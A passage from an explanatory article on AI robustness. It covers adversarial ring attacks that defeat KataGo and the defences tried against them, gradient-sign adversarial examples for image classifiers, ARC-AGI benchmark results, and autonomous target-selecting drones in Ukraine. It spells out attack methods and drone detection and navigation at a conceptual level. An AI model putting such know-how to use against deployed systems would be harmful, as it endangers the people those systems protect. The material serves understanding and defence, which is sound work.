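| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of games, with a margin of error of about 12 points because only 50 games were played.

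The attacker was not a strong player. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo easily beats novices, so the three form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had expected such circles to become rare among highly skilled players.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so a request for help triggered by that drop would have come too late.

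Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He also used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, another leading program. The attacking program itself, which loses to novices, still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either.

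### Why the network misjudged rings

In the discussion below the article *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that KataGo's network had learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. The network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. It could count a long group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the network can carry the total round again and count the same liberties twice.

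Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones attacking it have eight. If each side fills one of the other's liberties per turn, the ring is captured first. Counting around the ring twice would give it twelve liberties and make it look safe.

Wu supported the idea by editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues found a related sign inside the network. Changing a single stone to break a ring strongly affected a few features in one layer. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation that a convolutional network had too few examples of rings.

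Later work contradicted the part about convolution. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

The shortage of examples is easier to establish. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method of counting that fails on them is right more than 99.9% of the time. Self-play is also unlikely to correct the error, because both sides use the same network. If its estimates don't show that a ring is weak, neither side has a reason to attack it, so games that would expose the mistake are rare.

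### Three defences

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from such positions, which was enough to make the original attacker lose nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against an improved network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks. They also tested two other defences, a transformer and a simulated arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. New attacks worked against all three defences.

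| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's or the transformer's visits | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, by an attacker from outside the arms race | 512 | 81% |
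| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker with the long ring won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But it needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it attacked, and people could easily avoid all these mistakes.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, Wu explained that rings differ in many ways, including their size, the space they enclose and the strength of the group inside. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of position. Learning to defend one kind did not teach the network enough about the rest.

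The gift attack instead exploited the Go rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones and then could not recapture because of this rule, which brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions did not change with the version of the rule in force. He suspects that the network failed to learn this exception to normal recapture because the choice of version almost never matters.

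Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their arms race. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to find situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an attacker for each one. In an encouraging result for language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training a model against an attacker that kept learning made the model more resistant to attacks on separate tests than training against a fixed attacker did.

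### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one while receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as territorial, with little fighting, so he was not repeating the ring attack. Before the match, he said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin needed two extra stones to win, whereas Pelrine had won after giving away nine. In Scientific American, Wu describes such programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

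The KataGo project announced its first official release with transformer networks on its training site on 29 July, and began moving its self-play to them in late August. According to the site, they are stronger and more efficient than the earlier models. The 2024 experiment suggests that a transformer alone will not remove the ring weakness. However, the network tested was weaker than KataGo's, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper network would help. No published test of the new networks against ring attacks is known.

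### Small changes that add up

An attacker can also make an image classifier fail with changes that a person would hardly notice. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to adjust the image:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. An input altered this way to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

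A linear model shows why such tiny changes can matter. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the model multiplies each number by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. A total of 2 means "tank" with a confidence of 0.88. An attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. If he lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one, all the changes push the total the same way:

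3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0314 = 4.8

The total falls from 2 to −2.8, and the confidence in "tank" falls from 0.88 to 0.06. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically shift by √3,072 × 0.05 × 0.0314, or about 0.09, and the confidence would almost always stay between 0.86 and 0.90. The chosen changes have 55 times the effect of random changes of the same size. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is greater for larger images. Deep networks are not linear overall, but many are nearly linear over such small distances.

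The best-known defence is to train on adversarial examples. RobustBench, a standard benchmark, tests this defence by attacking CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of the benchmark's ranking. The top network, published in 2023 and trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly but only 71.1% under attack. Codesota's *Adversarial Robustness*, an unofficial tracker, still ranked it first in 2026, but the tracker lists only three results and may have missed newer ones. Even on unaltered images, the network's accuracy was about five points below that of the best ordinary network in the ImageNetV2 study.

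### Marines in a cardboard box

The benchmark limits how far each pixel may change, but a real opponent has no such limit. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises a test that Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, US Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected.

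All eight Marines got past the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root of DARPA, who told Scharre the story, gave no detection rate for people who simply walked. If the system caught 95% of them and its misses were independent, eight walkers would all get past about once in 26 billion attempts. The Marines all succeeded because they chose ways of moving that the training data lacked.

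This is an anecdote about an experimental system, and Scharre himself cautioned that it did not show what AI could do in 2023. But the Marines succeeded within a day and without calculating gradients. They only had to guess what the system had learned, which must have been easier because they had supplied its examples.

### Chance and choice

A very rare situation hardly affects a test score or crash rate, but an opponent who can choose the situation will pick one that the program handles badly, even if it was rare in the test. Suppose a Go program loses 1% of ordinary games and every game with a large ring, and rings occur in one game in a thousand. It would lose about 1.1% of its games overall, but about 97% against an opponent who can force a ring in 97% of games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that the positions that defeat KataGo rarely occur in human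 games, but that a simple strategy reliably produces them.

When conditions change by chance, engineers can in principle measure the new frequencies and reweight their results, as the makers of the invented day-and-night detector could have done. But an enemy's choices depend on the detector's weaknesses, so any frequencies measured before a repair may be out of date after it. Adding random variety to training is not a reliable substitute for preparing against an opponent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this with programs that had learned small games by self-play, while an attacker removed some of their available moves. Training with randomly missing moves improved the average result only from −2.45 to −1.82, and training with a collection of fixed random restrictions did not help (−2.64).

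An enemy can exploit a weakness only if he can discover it, for example by studying a copy of the software or a captured drone, and can create the situation that triggers it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker. Developers can apply a similar test by giving a skilled team a fixed amount of time to defeat a system. If the team fails, they learn roughly how much effort the system can withstand, but a better-equipped opponent may still succeed. Ordinary use is a much weaker test. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo for about three years before the attacks, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses.

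## Puzzles and games built to be unfamiliar

KataGo learned by playing itself, and it played badly in positions that self-play had rarely produced. Three years before those attacks, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, using a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The puzzles long served as evidence that deep networks only match patterns. In 2026 large language models, which are networks trained mainly on text, solved nearly all of a harder set, and then a collection of games whose rules they had to discover by playing. These results are the strongest challenge to the pattern-matching view.

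### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Engineers can raise a program's score on a known task with more training examples or with rules they write themselves. The score may then reflect their effort more than the program's ability to learn. Chollet therefore relates skill to what the system needed to reach it. For a task that the system has learned to do well, his measure depends roughly on this ratio:

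generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about a task built into a system before it starts learning, and experience is the data it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test requires beyond that experience. Suppose two systems, both with priors of 1, reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If one needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 499, their scores are 0.5 / (1 + 4) = 0.1 and 0.5 / (1 + 499) = 0.001.

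Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real network, because Chollet defines them using the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find. ARC is instead designed to keep the priors and experience small. Its puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each comes with a few examples.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

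### One puzzle

A typical ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that some black cells have turned yellow. After comparing the pairs, a person sees that the yellow cells are the ones the green lines enclose completely, and that lines touching only at their corners still count as closed. She then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, with every cell the right colour. Guessing won't work, since a 10 by 10 grid with ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one is little help.

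*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format. Leading models scored about 3% on them in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, had by then released ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of challenge made up of 135 small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols.

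A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level at the launch was

(human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

with later levels counting more. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

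ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an average player would score much lower. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible, because a player who solves every level with 1.44 times the baseline number of actions would score 48%.

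The best model scored 0.37% at the release in March 2026, and a revision of ARC Prize's paper the next month raised the top score to 0.50%. The models had to read the grid as well as discover the rules, so perception may have been part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) tried to separate these two tasks by recreating five of the games as short strings of text, though some of the puzzles were too spatial to convert exactly. Another test suggests that reading the grid was not the main obstacle. With software that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

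Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with Opus 5 for comparison.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
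|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Two of these models solve about four in five of the puzzles but score under 6% on the games. A model that is good at finding a rule from a few examples is evidently not always good at finding one by experiment, although both tests are meant to measure how well a system handles novelty.

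### What the model remembers between moves

The November scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the result also depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike. A model can carry forward the notes it writes, but loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed for that model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses what OpenAI calls compaction to condense older parts of a long conversation.

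| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When reasoning was preserved, the effort setting made little difference. When it was not preserved, Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put its ideas into the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

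OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

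Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers discount the 99.9% because it required a harness that rival developers can't use. That objection is fair when ranking models from different companies. For a comparison with humans, though, the Provider Adapter result is arguably more natural, because people also remember their earlier thoughts during a game. General memory is also a very different kind of help from software that people wrote for a single game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet instead rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost.

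On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, and it covers only people who completed the level. Even so, the result contradicts ARC Prize's expectation that models would need many more actions than people.

### How the models improved

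Laboratories publish little about how they trained these models, but the main methods are known. One is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, writing out many intermediate steps each time, and gets two answers right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes the steps in each successful attempt more probable, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in each failed attempt less probable, with a strength of 0.25. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach.

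Long chains of reasoning help because a network performs a limited number of calculations for each word it produces. It can use each intermediate result it writes down in the next step, so a longer chain allows a longer calculation. ARC Prize (2025) considers models that reason this way as significant an invention as language models themselves.

Another method is to have the model write a program during the attempt. For the puzzle with the green lines, it might write code that colours every black cell with green on both sides. The software runs the code on the example grids and reports any wrong cells to the model, which revises the code. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop and considers it the main advance of 2025. It works because the examples can be used to test each program. If a wrong program has a 10% chance of reproducing any one example, independently of the others, only 0.1% of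 wrong programs will reproduce all three. But if a system tries 5,000 wrong programs, about five will pass on average, so it still needs a way to choose among those that pass, such as preferring the shortest.

Some systems also adjust the network's weights on the examples of a single puzzle before answering, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of these methods. Engineers can create more examples by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. The network's weights therefore change for each new puzzle, unlike those of most image classifiers and detectors in cars and weapons, which stay fixed during use.

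Writing programs also helps models play the games. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-year prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. In a separate test, Astra had access to a code interpreter and built its own tools for the maze game. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. A wrong prediction showed that it had misunderstood a rule. On the Standard harness, where it could not run code, Astra described the games in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening a coloured part.

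Developers may also have trained models on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Anthropic has not explained the gain, so this remains conjecture.

### Better at novelty, or better prepared?

The results rule out the crudest version of the pattern-matching view, in which a network only retrieves stored answers. The main scores come from unpublished games, which Astra often mastered with less trial and error than people needed. The remaining dispute is over how different a new task can be before this ability fails.

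If a company trained a model on thousands of invented grid games with keys, patrols, mirrors and hidden goals, an unpublished ARC game might still closely resemble the games the model had practised on. The action count would not reflect this preparation, because it measures only the experience a model gains within the game. Chollet's ratio also divides by priors, which would include everything the model had learned from practice games. A model that needed half as many actions as a person could therefore still be the less efficient learner, and nobody outside the laboratories has the information to tell.

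Guanghan Ning built a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, with a far smaller lead over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considered these results consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the same genre of game.

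Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. He compared this to coding, where models first mastered simple benchmarks and then a much wider range of work as researchers added harder cases. On that account, wider coverage gradually becomes hard to distinguish from general ability. The Witness results cover Opus 5, so they don't show whether Astra and later models have the same weakness.

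The laboratories and ARC Prize interpret the scores differently. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) casts doubt on whether such tests could settle the question, because they may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

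Large networks no longer fail persistently on ARC, which weakens another sceptical argument. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) treats that failure as support for the view that the networks' design does not ensure systematic reasoning, the ability to recombine known rules reliably. The design still does not ensure it, but the claim needs other evidence, such as the unusual game on which Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

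### Brittle reasoning in 2024 and 2025

Much of the earlier evidence against reasoning in language models came from two papers by Apple researchers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that accuracy varied between versions of the same problem. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five.

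*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a rebuttal that the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs, so a model asked to list every move could reach its output limit even if it knew how to solve the puzzle. Models could write a short program that produced the moves. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. GSM-Symbolic found a real weakness in the models of its time, but both papers are now dated, and neither tested any of the models that solved ARC-AGI-3.

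### What a turn-based game leaves out

ARC Prize argued in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games require players to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan and adapt, as real tasks do. That is true, but the games remove much of what made the failures in cars and weapons dangerous. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, deliberately combines data, time, computing power and risk into a single count of actions.

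A model can reason for minutes before a move without losing points, because the game does not advance until the model acts, whereas a car keeps moving while its software computes.

The count also excludes cost, which ARC Prize reports separately. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817. At most 110 of the 135 games are unpublished, so that is at least $171 per game, compared with about $13 per game for a human tester, plus $5 if the tester completed it. The survey of ARC methods found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand, so the price may fall quickly. Even the current price might not matter much for a car. If a car needed such help once every 2,500 miles, as in the invented example of rare scenes, $171 would add about 7 cents per mile, and the delay would be a greater problem than the cost.

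The games also give the model an exact text version of every grid, with no fog, glare or missing objects. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single press is enough to learn what a button does in that situation. If the display showed the wrong one of two possible effects 20% of the time, a player who pressed the button five times and went with the majority would still be wrong about 6% of the time. She would also use five times as many actions, which under the scoring formula would reduce a perfect score to 4%.

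A mistake in a game only uses up actions. Two players who both finish a level in 20 actions get the same score, even if one of them lost a life. Players rely on this to explore, because they discover a dangerous square by stepping on it, and then they try again. The Waymo car in San Antonio could not safely find out how deep the floodwater was by driving into it.

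## Drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a building just short of it and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and left its software to choose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. According to The Insider, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

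### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times published the story in August, relying on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made mostly of foam and plywood. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the investigation, it was flying in a group of about six. The table lists the main findings about these drones.

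| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| They had cameras but no antennas, and the group sent no radio signals | No operator steered them during the attack | An operator could have fixed the exact target before launch |
| They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars | They could run an image-recognition network on board | The network may not have controlled this particular attack |
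| Investigators could view terrain pictures stored in the computer | They could navigate without satellite signals | A drone can also navigate this way to a target that a person chose |
| Investigators could read the code, which they say showed what kinds of object the drones had learned to attack | They could look for targets themselves | This drone may not have found one before it crashed |

The findings make it likely that drones of this type choose their final targets. The intended target of the drone that killed the three civilians is less certain, because investigators infer it from the code and the destination. Almost all the evidence also comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, and said it does not sell them in Russia. But Times reporters had taken those photographs inside two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza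 notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the Times article.

The deaths do not by themselves show that the recogniser made a mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software may have identified a propane tank correctly and then failed to fly around an obstacle. If the drone had reached the tanks, burning propane could have killed people at the station instead. If the investigators are right, someone chose a petrol station as the destination and propane tanks as a target category, and a more accurate network would only have carried out those choices more reliably.

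### Two earlier reports

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes an incident from May 2025 that would be more informative about target recognition. Seven Russian drones of another type, the V2U, reportedly detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. If the report is accurate, the software treated a crowd that included civilians as a target. But an operator may have had some contact with the drones, because V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile-phone modems. Only those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication.

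Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers without human supervision about two years earlier. According to dev.ua, the drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an onboard model searched for targets. He said that whatever the drones found in the area "will be dead". SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control* describes their use as a one-time test near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

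The evidence for this claim is much weaker. AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers* says there was no video of the attacks. Drones with human pilots later found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, but the area was heavily contested and something else could have killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Even if the killings happened as Kokhanovskyy says, nobody can check what the drones recognised or whether any of the dead had been trying to surrender.

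### How a drone finds and follows a target

A drone that selects its own target needs a detector, a way to navigate and a way to steer the final approach. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train the detector on thousands of images of broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a detector that anyone can download. For each video frame, the network proposes boxes that might contain an object. It gives each box one score for containing any object and another for each category, then multiplies the object score by each category score. A box with 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "truck" gets a confidence of 0.72 for "truck". The software then discards boxes below a chosen threshold and those that largely overlap a higher-scoring box.

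The categories can be very broad. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier report by Bondar, describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR that fits on many kinds of drone. It can detect infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and other things from a kilometre away. CSIS doesn't say whether ZIR detects civilian cars so that the drone can avoid them or so that it can attack the ones soldiers use.

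To navigate without satellite signals, the drone compares its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain and looks for the position where the two match best. This corrects the errors that build up when it relies only on its speed and heading. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, the drone is 800 metres off course after 40 kilometres. A good match every kilometre would keep the error to about 20 metres. Snow or destroyed buildings can make the ground look different from the stored pictures, so navigation is also vulnerable to distribution shift.

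Terminal guidance takes over once the drone has locked on to something. In each new frame, the software finds the patch that looks most like the target and steers to keep it in the centre. It can do this after jamming has cut the radio link. The standard Molniya has this function but no detector for recognising types of object. An operator picks the target, and the software follows whatever stands out by its contrast and movement. If the lock slips from a truck to a car beside it, such software has no category label that could reveal the mistake.

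With ordinary terminal guidance, a person sees and chooses the target before the machine takes over. According to the investigators, people in Zaporizhzhia chose a place and a list of target categories, and the machine chose the specific target.

### Why armies want machine guidance

Radio control often fails when the drone is closest to its target. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. A drone that locks on from outside that zone can complete the attack without a signal. Operators also see the video with a delay of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres. Software on the drone reacts much faster. It also reduces training, since operators can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less, and lets Ukraine fight a larger army with fewer people.

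CSIS found that machine guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army needs an average of 6.7 drones (1 / 0.15) for one success at a 15% rate, but only 1.3 at 75%. This roughly fits CSIS's estimate that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) described the increase as "three- or four-fold", which is true only if the old success rate was near 20%, since going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold increase.

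The figure comes from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not from a trial with a published number of flights. Several interviewees agreed on it, but some of them make such systems. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS says highly skilled operators typically succeed 30 to 50% of the time without machine guidance, so their gain would be closer to twofold.

The figure covers strikes in which the operator has already confirmed the target. The drone succeeds if it hits within a "reasonable radius", usually somewhere on a tank or trench rather than at a particular weak point. This is good evidence that software can steer a drone to a target a person has chosen, but it does not measure how often software chooses the right target. Better steering also makes a wrong choice more dangerous. If a drone selects a civilian car, raising its hit rate from 15% to 75%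 makes it five times as likely to hit that car.

One argument for letting the drone choose is that it needs no radio link, so it can search beyond the range of its operator's signal and in places where jamming is constant. Some developers also argue that it can identify targets more precisely than a tired pilot watching a poor video feed. That is plausible for familiar equipment in clear view, but no public test of these drones reports how often they attack the wrong object. In *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* (June 2025), the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets and to retrain the models for new or complex environments. The newer Russian drones probably no longer need an operator to identify each target, but they still need training images that match the place where they fly.

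### When military objects are rare

Like the imaginary tank recogniser, even an accurate detector will mostly pick the wrong things if there are few right ones in view. Suppose that 1 object in 200 in the search area is military, and that the detector flags 95% of military objects and 2% of all others. With b for the military share, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

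share of alerts that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Among 20,000 objects, 100 are military and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 398 of the 19,900 others, so only 95 of its 493 alerts, or about 19%, are right. A drone that attacked the first object it flagged would be attacking something civilian about four times out of five.

The next table uses the same detector and changes only the area. The last column shows the highest false-alarm rate at which 99% of alerts would be right. A weapon needs that level of accuracy if hitting a civilian object is 99 times as bad as letting a military one go.

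| Military share of objects | Alerts that are right | False-alarm rate needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 1 in 104 |
| 1 in 20 | 71% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 19% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2% | 1 in 208,000 |

By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate in the third row is low enough would require testing the system on about 62,000 independent civilian objects without a single false alarm. Those objects would also have to resemble the ones in the area where the drone will fly.

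Requiring two alerts on the same object before the drone attacks helps if the errors are independent. The detection rate then falls to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.04%, and about 92% of the confirmed alerts are correct. But two frames taken a moment apart by the same camera are nearly the same, so a farm trailer that looks like a rocket launcher in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

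Choosing the area is more reliable, as in the planners' argument for a declared war zone at sea. Along a trench line that civilians have left, most vehicles may be military. Kokhanovskyy describes his test as an attack on a limited area near the front. But in a city, almost everything a drone can see is civilian. No choice of detector removes the effect, although the percentages in this example are invented because neither army publishes detection or false-alarm rates.

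### What the law asks and a camera cannot see

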